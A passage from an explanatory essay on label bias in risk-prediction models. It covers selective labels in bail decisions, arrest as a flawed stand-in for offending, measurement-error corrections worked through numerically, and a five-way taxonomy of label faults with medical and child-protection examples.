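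A trial's estimate of a treatment's effect can correct for past treatment only when some treated people still have the bad outcome. The method scales up the number of those outcomes to estimate how many would have occurred without treatment. Defendants can't miss court dates while they are in jail, so there are no missed dates to scale up.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections for selective data often fail even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision. One reason is a lack of positivity. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, there are no similar released defendants to give extra weight to. The same research group later developed a method, described by Guerdan and colleagues, that uses the experts' decision as the label wherever they consistently agree. This fills the gap with human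 judgement, much as counting intensive care as a bad outcome does. If all the experts are wrong about a group of people, the model will learn their mistake.

### An arrest is not the same as an offence

Even if judges released everyone, so that no outcomes were missing, a model meant to predict new offences would still have a faulty label, because developers usually train such models on new arrests. Many offences lead to no arrest, and police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing. Guerdan and colleagues cite research by Butcher and others on marijuana enforcement, which found that differences in arrest rates between Black and white defendants distort the re-arrest label.

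The arithmetic is similar to that of selective testing in medicine. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 released defendants, of whom 200 commit another offence. Police catch 60 of the 200 in the first neighbourhood and 120 in the second, where they patrol more. A model that includes neighbourhood predicts a risk of 6% in the first and 12% in the second. A model without it predicts 9% for everyone, which is below the true 20% but treats the two groups alike.

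Adding neighbourhood therefore makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at comparing how likely people are to offend. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that uninformative data does no harm, so developers should use all the data they have. In this example, neighbourhood is informative, but about policing rather than offending.

*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) addresses labels that are both affected by a decision and measured badly. Let $Y^*(t)$ be the true outcome under decision $t$ and $Y(t)$ the recorded one. The method assumes a false positive rate $\alpha_t$ and a false negative rate $\beta_t$ for each decision. If both rates are known, the true risk is

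$$P(Y^*(t)=1 \mid X) = \frac{P(Y(t)=1 \mid X) - \alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t - \beta_t}$$

This correction requires the error rates to be the same for everyone who received a given decision, but they differ between the two neighbourhoods. Police missed 55% of offenders overall, so the correction divides both predictions by 0.45. This gives about 13% and 27%, when the true figure is 20% in each. The corrected predictions have the right average, but the second neighbourhood still appears twice as dangerous as the first.

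### Five ways a label can be wrong

Guerdan and colleagues sort these problems into five types, and the medical cases fit among them.

| Fault | What happened | Medical case | Child protection or bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label measures something other than the target | Spending stands in for illness | Arrest stands in for offending |
| Intervention effects | A past decision changed the outcome | Hospital care may have prevented pneumonia deaths | An investigation prevented another referral |
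| Selective labels | The outcome is known only after one of the possible decisions | Only tested patients have a test result | Only released defendants can miss court |
| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on facts about the person | Doctors admitted the severe cases | Workers more often investigated people with a history of abuse |
| Confounding | An unrecorded fact affected both decision and outcome | A doctor saw how ill the patient looked | A worker heard worrying details on the phone |

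One label can have several of these faults. For example, Guerdan and colleagues list stroke diagnoses under measurement error, but a diagnosis that depends on a scan is also a selective label. Fixing one fault may leave the others. A court could solve the problem of missing outcomes and still be predicting arrests.

When a decision can't change the outcome, the only problem left with the label is measurement error. For example, a radiologist's reading of an X-ray doesn't alter the knee, so the label for a model that grades the knee's current condition can be inaccurate, but the reading can't have distorted it by changing the knee. Most research on how people work with models has used tasks like this. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments and found that 66 assumed that the label equalled the target, that people and the model had the same information, and that decisions didn't affect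 outcomes. None of the 72 tested what happens when past interventions have changed the label.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which Chouldechova and others devised for child-welfare models. The developer imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what could still go wrong. Any concerns that remain are about the label. For example, a model that perfectly predicted death in hospital would still rate an asthma patient as safe if hospital care was going to save that patient.

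Guerdan and colleagues also call a model with the wrong target "misaligned", a word that AI safety researchers use for systems built to optimise an objective that differs from what people wanted. In both cases, someone has put a measurable quantity in place of the real aim. But a risk model only calculates a number and takes no action to raise its own score. In the radiotherapy example, the AUC rose because doctors withheld treatment. Guerdan and colleagues' framework excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions.

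Guerdan and colleagues also discuss professionals who distrust a model's advice. Managers may attribute this distrust to a general dislike of algorithms and press staff to follow the scores. The researchers found no experiment that showed how to tell such dislike from justified doubt, and the recorded outcomes can also be misleading. If a call worker overrides a low risk score and the investigation then makes a child safer, the records will show no second referral, and the worker will appear to have been wrong.
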